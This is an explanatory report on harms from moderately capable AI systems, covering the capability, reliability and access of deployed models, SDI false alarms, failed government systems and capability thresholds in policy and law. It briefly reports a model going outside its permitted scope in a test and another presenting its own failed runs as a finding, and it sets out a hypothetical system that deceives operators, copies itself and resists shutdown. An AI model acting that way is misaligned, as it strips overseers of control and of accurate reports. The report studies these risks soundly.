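# Harms from moderately capable AI in wide deployment, and how far to prepare policy in advance

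## What counts as a moderately capable system, and what gives it power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft letters, write software and answer questions for a great many people. Some also help assess which defendants are likely to reoffend or which children may be at risk at home. A system can do damage without being especially capable if enough people rely on it, or if an organisation gives it control over money, benefits, weapons or infrastructure. Much of the public worry about AI, however, concerns future systems far more capable than any person.

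Debate about such systems centers on how serious the harm from them can be and how much institutions should prepare before more capable systems arrive. These are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Someone can be alarmed by today's software without wanting heavy preparation for tomorrow's, mainly because the first question is about systems already in use and the second is about systems that nobody has built yet.

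| | Prepare a lot in advance | Prepare little in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderately capable systems can cause catastrophe** | Organisations already give such systems enough authority for a disaster, and will give better ones more. Laws and defences should come first. | The danger lies in systems now in use. Existing law can deal with those, and planning for imagined successors draws staff and attention away. |
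| **Moderately capable systems cause only limited harm** | Today's errors are a nuisance, but far more able systems could be catastrophic and might arrive faster than a legislature can act. | People notice errors and repair them, and institutions adjust as they did to earlier technologies. Rules written early rest on guesses. |

A reasonable person could hold any of the four positions, so persuading someone about the harms does not determine what they will think about preparation.

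Advance preparation means having laws, staff, monitoring, plans and defences in place before the harm they address. Early restriction is narrower and means limiting the building, release or use of AI because of expected rather than demonstrated harm. Someone can favour extensive preparation with very little restriction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly that position in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. They want policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience (a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm), and they argue that drastic controls would backfire if AI turns out to be a technology like electricity or the internet.

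### One model in two jobs

Suppose a benefits agency buys a single language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. In one office, a caseworker pastes notes into the model, then corrects and signs the letter it drafts. In another office, the same model reads each application, decides whether the household qualifies, and releases or refuses the payment without anyone checking.

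Capability is what an AI system can do at its best on a given kind of task. The agency bought one model, so both offices have the same capability available. Capability is specific to a kind of task because even the strongest models are better at some tasks than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped that index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

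Reliability is how consistently a system performs a task correctly under real conditions. The agency's model might work out eligibility perfectly from a clean form but make mistakes when a wage slip is blurred or a claimant has changed her name. Narayanan and Kapoor call this difference between what a system can do and what it does consistently the "capability-reliability gap". One of their examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs during testing had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data partly contained the answer.

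Access means the data, tools, accounts, equipment and people that a system can reach. The drafting aid reaches whatever the caseworker pastes in, while the approval system reaches case files, bank details and the payment ledger. A system may also be able to reach more than its owner intended. The launch announcement for a recent model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of this, in which OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went outside the scope it had set. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

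Power is a system's ability to change the world, and it depends on access and authority as well as capability. Some writers conclude that power, not intelligence, makes AI dangerous. The two offices use the same model, but the agency lets it do different things in each. A bad draft has no effect until a person signs it, while a bad refusal leaves a family without money for rent. In practice this difference can shrink, because a caseworker with ninety letters to sign before five o'clock may stop reading them, which gives the drafting aid more power than it officially has.

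A system can have power over people without using modern methods. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes. Most had important consequences for the person, and most used simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

Wide deployment means use by very many people or organisations, or in decisions that affect very many people. The drafting aid would qualify if every office in the country adopted it. A single installation of the approval system could qualify if it were used in decisions about two million households.

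### Why "moderately capable" is relative

A moderately capable system does useful work but makes mistakes that a competent person would not. It could not gain or keep power by its own abilities, so it has only the power that people have given it. Because the definition is based on comparison with a competent person at a particular job, the same model can be far more than moderately capable at one job and less than competent at another.

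The best models of late 2026 are hard to describe as "moderately capable" because they prove famous theorems but do less well at ordinary office work. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and OpenAI adds that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standard they apply to human colleagues, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

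That figure does not mean that the models were two thirds of the way to replacing anyone. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that the models may have earned the easier marks, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work had a person submitted it. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return any answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under study. A competent researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably catch the mistake before writing it up as a discovery.

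Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the two at the top of its own index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. The October results may partly explain why. In that round, Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. For example, when Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, it included so much information that the chart communicated nothing well. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart.

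The result "none on any task" is less damning than it sounds. Before the October round, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will tend to be ones that models fail. Epoch's work is also research and publishing, which is quite different from processing claims. The result is still substantial evidence, because it measures something that conventional benchmarks miss. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks that imitate paid digital work and found their tasks too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that a model could do a whole job.

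What a model does when it does not know an answer matters too. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics. It then calculates what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

| Model | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
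|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The two GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Knowing more does not make a model guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second only to Fable 5.2 for the share of questions it gets right, and it has the highest rate in the table. Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly, so at its rate of 11% it gives about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. A model with the same knowledge and a rate of 50% would give 21. In the benefits agency, "I don't know" sends a file to a caseworker, whereas a confident guess sends money to the wrong household or none to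 the right one. (The questions test general knowledge, so the rates are better for comparing models than for forecasting errors in an agency's files.)

Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, sees the weakness elsewhere. He tried Fable 5.2 before its release and judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes the remaining shortfall as jagged, meaning that the model still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, but he says these gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". His description fits Epoch's findings about judgment better than it fits the table, though he was writing about one new model, and an agency may well be running an older or cheaper one.

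All of this concerns the first half of the definition, making errors that a competent person would not. It leaves open whether the strongest models could gain or keep power through their own abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so a model that handles a research brief badly may still be more than moderately capable at other tasks.

### From a model to a harm

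A flawed model harms nobody until someone uses it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the route from model to harm into five steps, and someone can intervene before each one. Their running example is a spear phishing attack (deceptive messages tailored to a particular person) against an arms manufacturer.

| Step | In the phishing example | What could stop or weaken it |
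|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that writes convincing messages | Leave out the dangerous ability, or train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | A cybercriminal gets access to the model | Release it in stages, or only through an online service that can cut off abusers |
| Use | The criminal automates phishing messages to the manufacturer's staff | Make staff names and contact details hard to find; make punishment a credible threat |
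| Initial harm | A message works, and the criminal reaches sensitive files | Train staff, flag suspect emails, let very few people open the files and only with colleagues' approval |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people die | Plant false documents among the real ones; reduce the incentive for staff with the unwritten know-how to work for that state |

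Measures at the development and diffusion stages change what a model can do or who can get it. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures taken after these stages, and they want societies to do much more of it.

The chain also covers unintended harm, as at the benefits agency. The "use" there is letting the model decide claims, the initial harm is a wrongful refusal, and the impact is the rent arrears and perhaps the eviction that follow. Bernardi and colleagues work through a similar case, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions because AI looks cheaper or better on average, until no one can oversee the important ones. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes roles until a system has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials for new drugs. Further along the chain, institutions can use human review and audits before anyone acts on a decision and,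 if those fail, remove the system from its role. At the agency, a quick appeal with back pay would not prevent the wrongful refusal but could prevent the eviction.

The last step can be anything from one missed rent payment to a national disaster, so it helps to distinguish three levels of severity. Harm to individuals falls on one person or a few, but it can be grave for them, as when someone loses a home because the system misread a form. Serious harm to large groups means death, lasting injury, ruin or loss of rights for many people, or smaller losses spread over a large population. Wrongly ordering tens of thousands of households to repay a year of benefits would count, and so would modestly underpaying several million people. Catastrophic harm is on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of institutions that a society depends on. A week-long failure of a payment system would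 not reach that level, but a failure long enough to stop the welfare state from functioning might. The boundaries between these levels are rough, and much of the disagreement about harm is over whether and how damage at one level can grow into damage at the next.

### How widely people use AI

The number of users is a poor guide to how much people rely on AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue for measuring how intensively people use it as well as how many have tried it. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so its use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which took three years from its first mass-market release to reach 20% of adults. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this comparison because it ignores hours of use and because a computer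 cost far more to buy than a chatbot costs to try. The figures are more than two years old and describe a much earlier generation of models.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also separate high-consequence uses from low-consequence ones, a distinction that the headline share of users does not show. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy an email once a quarter appears in the figures as one user, and a benefits agency whose model stops payments to thousands of households as one organisation, with the households left out.

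## The view that power, not intelligence, makes AI dangerous

Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that any threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, not the smart ones people worry about. AI systems tend to be very good in one narrow area and useless outside it. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, could only play chess, and it needed a person to move the pieces.

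People find it hard to keep in mind that a machine can excel in one area and fail in others, because a human who plays world-class chess is usually sharp in other ways too. They therefore trust the machine outside its area. For example, a medical program might recommend the wrong treatment when a patient has a disease it cannot diagnose. Bundy wants designers to have a duty to build systems that detect when they have reached their limits and warn the user.

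Bundy expected a "zoo" of specialised machines, but by late 2026 a single model could draft letters, write software and prove theorems. People can still make the mistake he describes with a general model. If it helps to solve famous problems in mathematics, users may wrongly assume that it can handle a research brief, which it then botches. They are perhaps even more likely to assume this of a general model, because they have seen it do well at so many other things.

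Bundy thought dumb machines threaten individual people but not humanity. He made an exception for a dumb machine with the autonomy to use weapons of mass destruction, and he thought the United States had come close to building one.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars") proposed satellites to detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers to destroy the missiles from space before they reached orbit. The system would have had to act within seconds, too fast for anyone to check a warning first.

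Bundy and many other computer scientists objected that the most likely outcome was a false alarm, which would trigger the war the system was supposed to prevent. (Bundy does not explain how, but Soviet commanders might well have mistaken the lasers for the start of an attack.) Earlier warning systems had raised false alarms, several of which Borning describes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

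| Date | The warning | The cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1956 | Unidentified jets over Turkey | A flock of swans | Three other false or misread reports arrived the same night. A US general reportedly feared that they would set off NATO's plan for a massive nuclear attack. |
| October 1960 | Massive Soviet missile attack, with 99.9% certainty | A radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon | Officers checked the warning and found it false. |
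| November 1979 | Missile attack | Someone ran a tape of simulated attack data on a computer with a mistaken link to the live warning system | The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighter aircraft took off. |
| June 1980 | Missiles from submarines and from Soviet territory | A faulty chip put random digits in the field for the number of missiles | About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines. Officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes 12 seconds. |

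Borning judged that the United States was nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. Its procedures relied on human judgment and gave people enough time to notice a computer error. In June 1980, officers became suspicious because different command posts were receiving different information and the displays followed no logical pattern. An earlier false alarm, caused by the moonrise, took 15 to 20 minutes to rule out, according to Thompson's 1980s article *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would have left people no time for such checks.

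Thompson argues that better engineering can't make the human check unnecessary, because designers would have to list in advance every situation that might affect the decision. Software can follow its specification perfectly and still mistake the moon for missiles if nobody thought to account for the moon. Developers can fix ordinary programs after they fail in use, but they would have no chance to fix a system that started a nuclear war.

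David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of defence projects, resigned from SDI's computing panel over a related worry. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he wrote that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first battle, and that the battle would be too short for anyone to step in or repair the program. He was mainly concerned that nobody could ever trust the system to work, whereas Bundy feared that it would fire when it shouldn't.

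Computer scientists did not all agree. A month after Parnas resigned, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in a letter that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI (McCarthy 1985). The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed testing the software with exhaustive simulated attacks, on the grounds that a computer cannot distinguish a simulation from a real attack. Thompson's argument applies to this proposal too. The people who write a simulation work from the same incomplete list of situations as the people who wrote the specification, so they will also leave out events like the moonrise. Simulation would catch plenty of ordinary bugs, but not the surprises that worried the critics.

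Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* notes that SDI was never built, so the danger its critics foresaw was never put to the test. The false alarms did happen, and the computers behind them were primitive even by the standards of their day. Those computers were dangerous because of the weapons they were linked to. Governments have since drawn a similar conclusion. The Science Museum Group's *AI can't be trusted with nuclear weapons* reports that the United States, France and Britain have pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

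### Marcus on "mediocre AI"

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus applied similar reasoning to everyday software. He distinguished the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) from that of "mediocre AI", by which he meant AI that is unreliable but widely deployed, with many users and broad access to the world. He pointed to Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software tool.

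He thinks the critical variable is "not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access. For example, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. The example is a good one partly because the obvious precaution is to guard the codes rather than rely on an intelligence test.

The disasters Marcus describes result mainly from people misusing AI. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just warned that criminals could use language models to write more convincing fraudulent messages in far greater numbers, and that terrorists could use them to gather information. Marcus added that terrorism of this kind, perhaps together with mass-produced propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or to the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than covid-19. He admitted that he had no idea how likely any of this was, and he gave little detail about how it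 would happen.

He also made three assumptions about language models, and they have fared differently since 2023.

- **Language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.** This is now hard to defend, given what models have since achieved in mathematics and other intellectual work.
- **Rapid self-improvement is not an immediate possibility.** This looks much less safe than it did, since AI systems already help to improve the algorithms and infrastructure that companies use to train AI.
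- **Language models are unreliable.** This still holds to some extent, since some of the leading models of late 2026 often guess when they do not know an answer.

The argument from power doesn't need the assumptions about AGI and self-improvement, which is why Marcus could doubt that superintelligence was close and still be worried. Unreliability matters more to his case, but only to the half about accidents, since criminals would rather have a system that works. Better models should therefore be more useful to criminals but cause fewer accidents per task, though people may respond by giving them more access. The worst misuse scenarios may also require a very capable assistant, in which case intelligence matters after all.

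### From capability to power to loss of control

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish more carefully between capability and power, which they think the word "intelligence" conflates. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, people who worry about AI should focus on power, the ability to change the world.

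The fear of losing control involves two causal steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so preventing the outcome requires blocking one of the two steps. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting a powerful system to act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step by keeping capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power.

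Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI come from older kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and designers can make important actions reversible. A benefits agency could apply all of these by letting a model recommend refusals without giving it the credentials to stop a payment. Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident in requiring a person to approve every decision, because they expect that the person would start approving decisions without checking them, or that the organisation would lose out to a less careful competitor.

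*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reaches a similar view by tracing how AI failures could turn into disasters. It explains why the same model can carry different risks in different places, as it did in the benefits agency's two offices. One copy may run in an isolated test environment while another talks to users, operates tools and contributes to important decisions. A model with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records, but the same model with write access could. Even a model that only produces text has some power if people act on its advice.

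Sienicki and Sienicki treat a system's effective power as a function of its capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination with others and surroundings. They don't specify the function, so it can't be used to calculate power, but it does include capability. The slogan "power, not intelligence" is therefore a little too strong, because a system often needs some ability to use its access. Still, a system with no intelligence can sometimes be dangerous. The chip that failed in June 1980 had none, and its failure led a hundred bomber crews to start their engines.

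Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a significant gap, because their optimism about the first step does not cover Bundy's exception, probably the clearest example of a simple system that could cause a catastrophe.

### Systems that do not work

A system can also have power without doing its job at all. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that critics of AI often share its salespeople's mistaken assumption that the products work. They reviewed 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm, and sorted the failures into four groups.

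| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Software that claims to infer criminality from a person's face |
| The engineering is bad | A formula for disability assistance in Idaho, built on data so poor that its makers had to discard two thirds of the records |
| The system fails once in use | Police in Las Vegas ran unsuitable photographs through facial recognition in almost half of one year's searches |
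| The seller misleads the buyer | ScaleFactor sold "AI" bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

Automated systems can do severe harm when governments act on their errors. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment claims as fraud. One claimant, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams taken by foreign students and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results but began cancelling visas anyway.

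These cases show that a system needs very little ability to ruin someone's life if a government acts on its output. They cannot show how often AI fails, because Raji and colleagues selected them for failure. The cases also raise a problem for Bundy's proposed duty to warn. Amazon said police should use its facial recognition software only at a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but it had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85% and buried the advice in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it did not know it had to change the default setting.

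In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can become too capable to control. That argument was easier to defend then, when fewer systems worked. But general-purpose models still fail, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applied Raji and colleagues' taxonomy of failures to them. It warned that people may rely too much on such models and be harmed when the models fall short.

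### How much harm the holders expect

People who agree that power makes AI dangerous disagree about how bad the harm could be. Bundy expects harm to individuals, except in the case of weapons of mass destruction. Raji and colleagues also describe harm to individuals, but in Michigan there were more than 20,000 cases. Marcus thinks many people could die. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative and worry more about inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy. They concede that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss.

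People who dismiss superintelligence differ on what they consider the real danger. In *AI Dangers*, published in the same journal issue as Bundy's article, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) wrote that the case for existential risk rests largely on "mere logical possibility". They were concerned about unemployment and said little about bad decisions by dumb machines.

Sienicki and Sienicki are probably the most careful about what follows from the argument. They agree that a system can cause serious harm without outperforming humans at everything, but they say this does not show that moderately capable systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Anyone who makes that claim still has to explain how the damage would spread and why neither safeguards nor recovery would stop it.

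### Can people take the power back?

All of these writers agree that AI systems get much of their power from people. An obvious objection is that people can take it back. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, which ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They say its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it. They add that organisations require AI to do well at minor tasks before giving it important ones.

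This works well for the robot, because its misbehaviour is obvious and nobody depends on it. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that an off switch is often a practical safeguard, but they point out that it works only if people notice the danger in time, can find and reach the parts responsible, and can stop them without causing something worse.

Speed can rule out the first of these, as it would have with SDI. Bundy also mentions the 2010 flash crash, a sudden market collapse in which very fast automated traders were involved. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few tasks require superhuman speed, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the whole. Thompson, however, thought reliable automatic safety systems for reactors would never exist. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have the stronger argument about reactors,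 since an automatic system can shut the reactor down when the situation is unclear. A missile-warning system has no equally safe default, because ignoring a real attack and responding to a false alarm are both disastrous.

Errors can also stay hidden, and here the objection looks weakest. In Idaho, people with disabilities reported sudden, drastic cuts to their assistance. When the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union tried to find out how the state had calculated the new amounts, it learned that the method was a trade secret. It took a class action and a court order to reveal it. The officials who reviewed appeals had the power to overrule the system, but they had not caught the problem because they felt that questioning its result was beyond their authority and expertise.

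Another danger is that organisations come to depend on a system. Raji and colleagues cite Indiana, where denials of welfare applications rose by 54% under an automated system and the governor persisted with it, having signed a $1.4 billion contract with a group of technology companies. An organisation can also lose the ability to manage without a system. A benefits agency that dismisses its caseworkers can still legally switch the model off, but may have nobody left who can process a claim. Sienicki and Sienicki think that independent backups, retained human expertise and rehearsed switchover procedures can reduce this problem, but an agency would have to pay for all of these while the model still appeared to be working.

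## The view that catastrophe requires high capability

Someone can accept the account of Idaho's secret formula and still doubt that such failures could grow into a catastrophe. People noticed the cuts and went to court, and the software did nothing to stop them. On this view, only a highly capable system could do damage that people cannot contain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) states the general idea that more capable AI systems create risks on a larger scale.

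The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Weak systems fail early and visibly, usually while little is at stake.
2. Once people notice a failure, they can switch the system off.
3. A weak system does not adapt to defeat correction. It won't hide its errors, copy itself to another computer or talk its operators out of a repair.
4. The harm from a weak system therefore has a limit. It can do only what its existing access allows, and only until someone steps in.
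5. A system that can plan, deceive and acquire resources escapes all of these limits. It can behave well until it is in a strong position, prevent people from switching it off, and find a way around each attempt to correct it.

People who hold this view can accept that weak systems may do serious harm, and do it often. They deny only that the harm can keep growing after people have noticed it.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

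In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares a dangerous AI agent with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an agent that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith accepts that AI systems that don't seek power may cause a lot of harm. But he finds it much harder to see how this harm could reach an existential scale, because he thinks the power these systems already have limits it and they won't resist when people intervene.

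His argument concerns systems that meet three conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | What drops out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion | The system might still seek power, but people could probably defeat it |
| Agentic planning | It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world | It has no objectives that power would serve, so there is no particular reason to expect it to seek any |
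| Strategic awareness | Its model of the world covers what it could achieve by gaining or keeping power over people | It may plan well but does not recognise power as a means to its objectives |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans, but it models only the game. A language model can write an excellent business plan without aiming to carry it out.

Meeting the conditions is only the first step in Carlsmith's argument. He also argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that some will seek power on a scale that permanently disempowers nearly everyone. In 2021 he put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

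A system can meet Carlsmith's bar for advanced capability without outperforming people at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. He says he set the bar at what is necessary for danger, not what is sufficient, and he doubts that any single threshold would be both.

Carlsmith's conclusion is also narrower than the claim that catastrophe requires high capability. It concerns existential catastrophe, from which humanity would never recover. Grey and Segerie distinguish this from disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. If a simple system started a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, Carlsmith's argument could still hold, but the broader claim would be false.

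### The lesson of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would release a much smaller model and withhold the full one because of concerns about malicious use. OpenAI later released larger versions in stages.

According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI's follow-up report found no malicious use of the versions of GPT-2 it had released, even though OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI still predicted in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that the problems with large models would grow over time.

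Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, went to a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2. He was there for Google and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) writes that he was basically right about GPT-2 but "right for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless only because it was so incompetent, and the people who warned about its successors were right to worry.

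The episode is good evidence against judging future models by the record of weaker ones, but it does little to show that weak systems are safe, because nobody had given GPT-2 authority over anything. Michigan's fraud-detection system did far more damage because the state acted on its output.

Carlini now thinks that different harms become possible at different levels of capability. In March 2025, he thought phishing on a huge scale would not need models much better than those already available. Mass surveillance would need slightly better ones, and mass unemployment considerably better ones. Helping one person build a biological weapon, or eliminating humanity, would take much more capable models still. If he is right, AI does not become dangerous at a single point, which makes rules harder to write.

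### Capability thresholds in company policy

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, or of training compute used as a proxy, at which extra safeguards or duties begin. Anthropic adopted a policy based on such thresholds in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version matched capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't implement them in time. Similar frameworks later served as a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act.

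The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these is whether a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon, and the other is whether it could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new one. The third threshold covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth covers systems that automate or greatly accelerate research, including AI research.

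Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI capabilities are improving at double the usual rate, or it expects them to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because gains compound, doubling the rate requires more than doubling the yearly gain. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improved threefold in a normal year, the overall gain would be ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean achieving two years' gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9), in one year.

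On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about a trend and the second is about a single model, but they show how hard it can be to tell when a company has met a threshold.

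Outside experts found it hard too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report from August and calculated from its figures that progress was running at 1.97 times the usual rate, just short of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic (2026) had admitted in February that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

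Crossing the threshold also requires less of Anthropic than it once did. The company now plans to log its critical AI development work and search the logs for signs of trouble, pursue ambitious security projects, and test its models systematically for misalignment. It also recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

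### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a first test of capability. Under the July 2026 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A regulator can apply this test without running the model, and the operation count is a rough guide to what the model can do.

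The threshold becomes a worse guide as developers learn to do more with the same compute. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described it as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would probably exceed within months. The law requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and experts and governments had urged it to, but the threshold was still the same in July. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold on other grounds. Since August 2, it has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

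### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California nearly adopted a similar approach two years earlier. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, according to The Hill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. They could also have been liable for harm.

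Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A supporter of capability thresholds could agree, since the objection is mainly that cost and compute are poor measures of capability.

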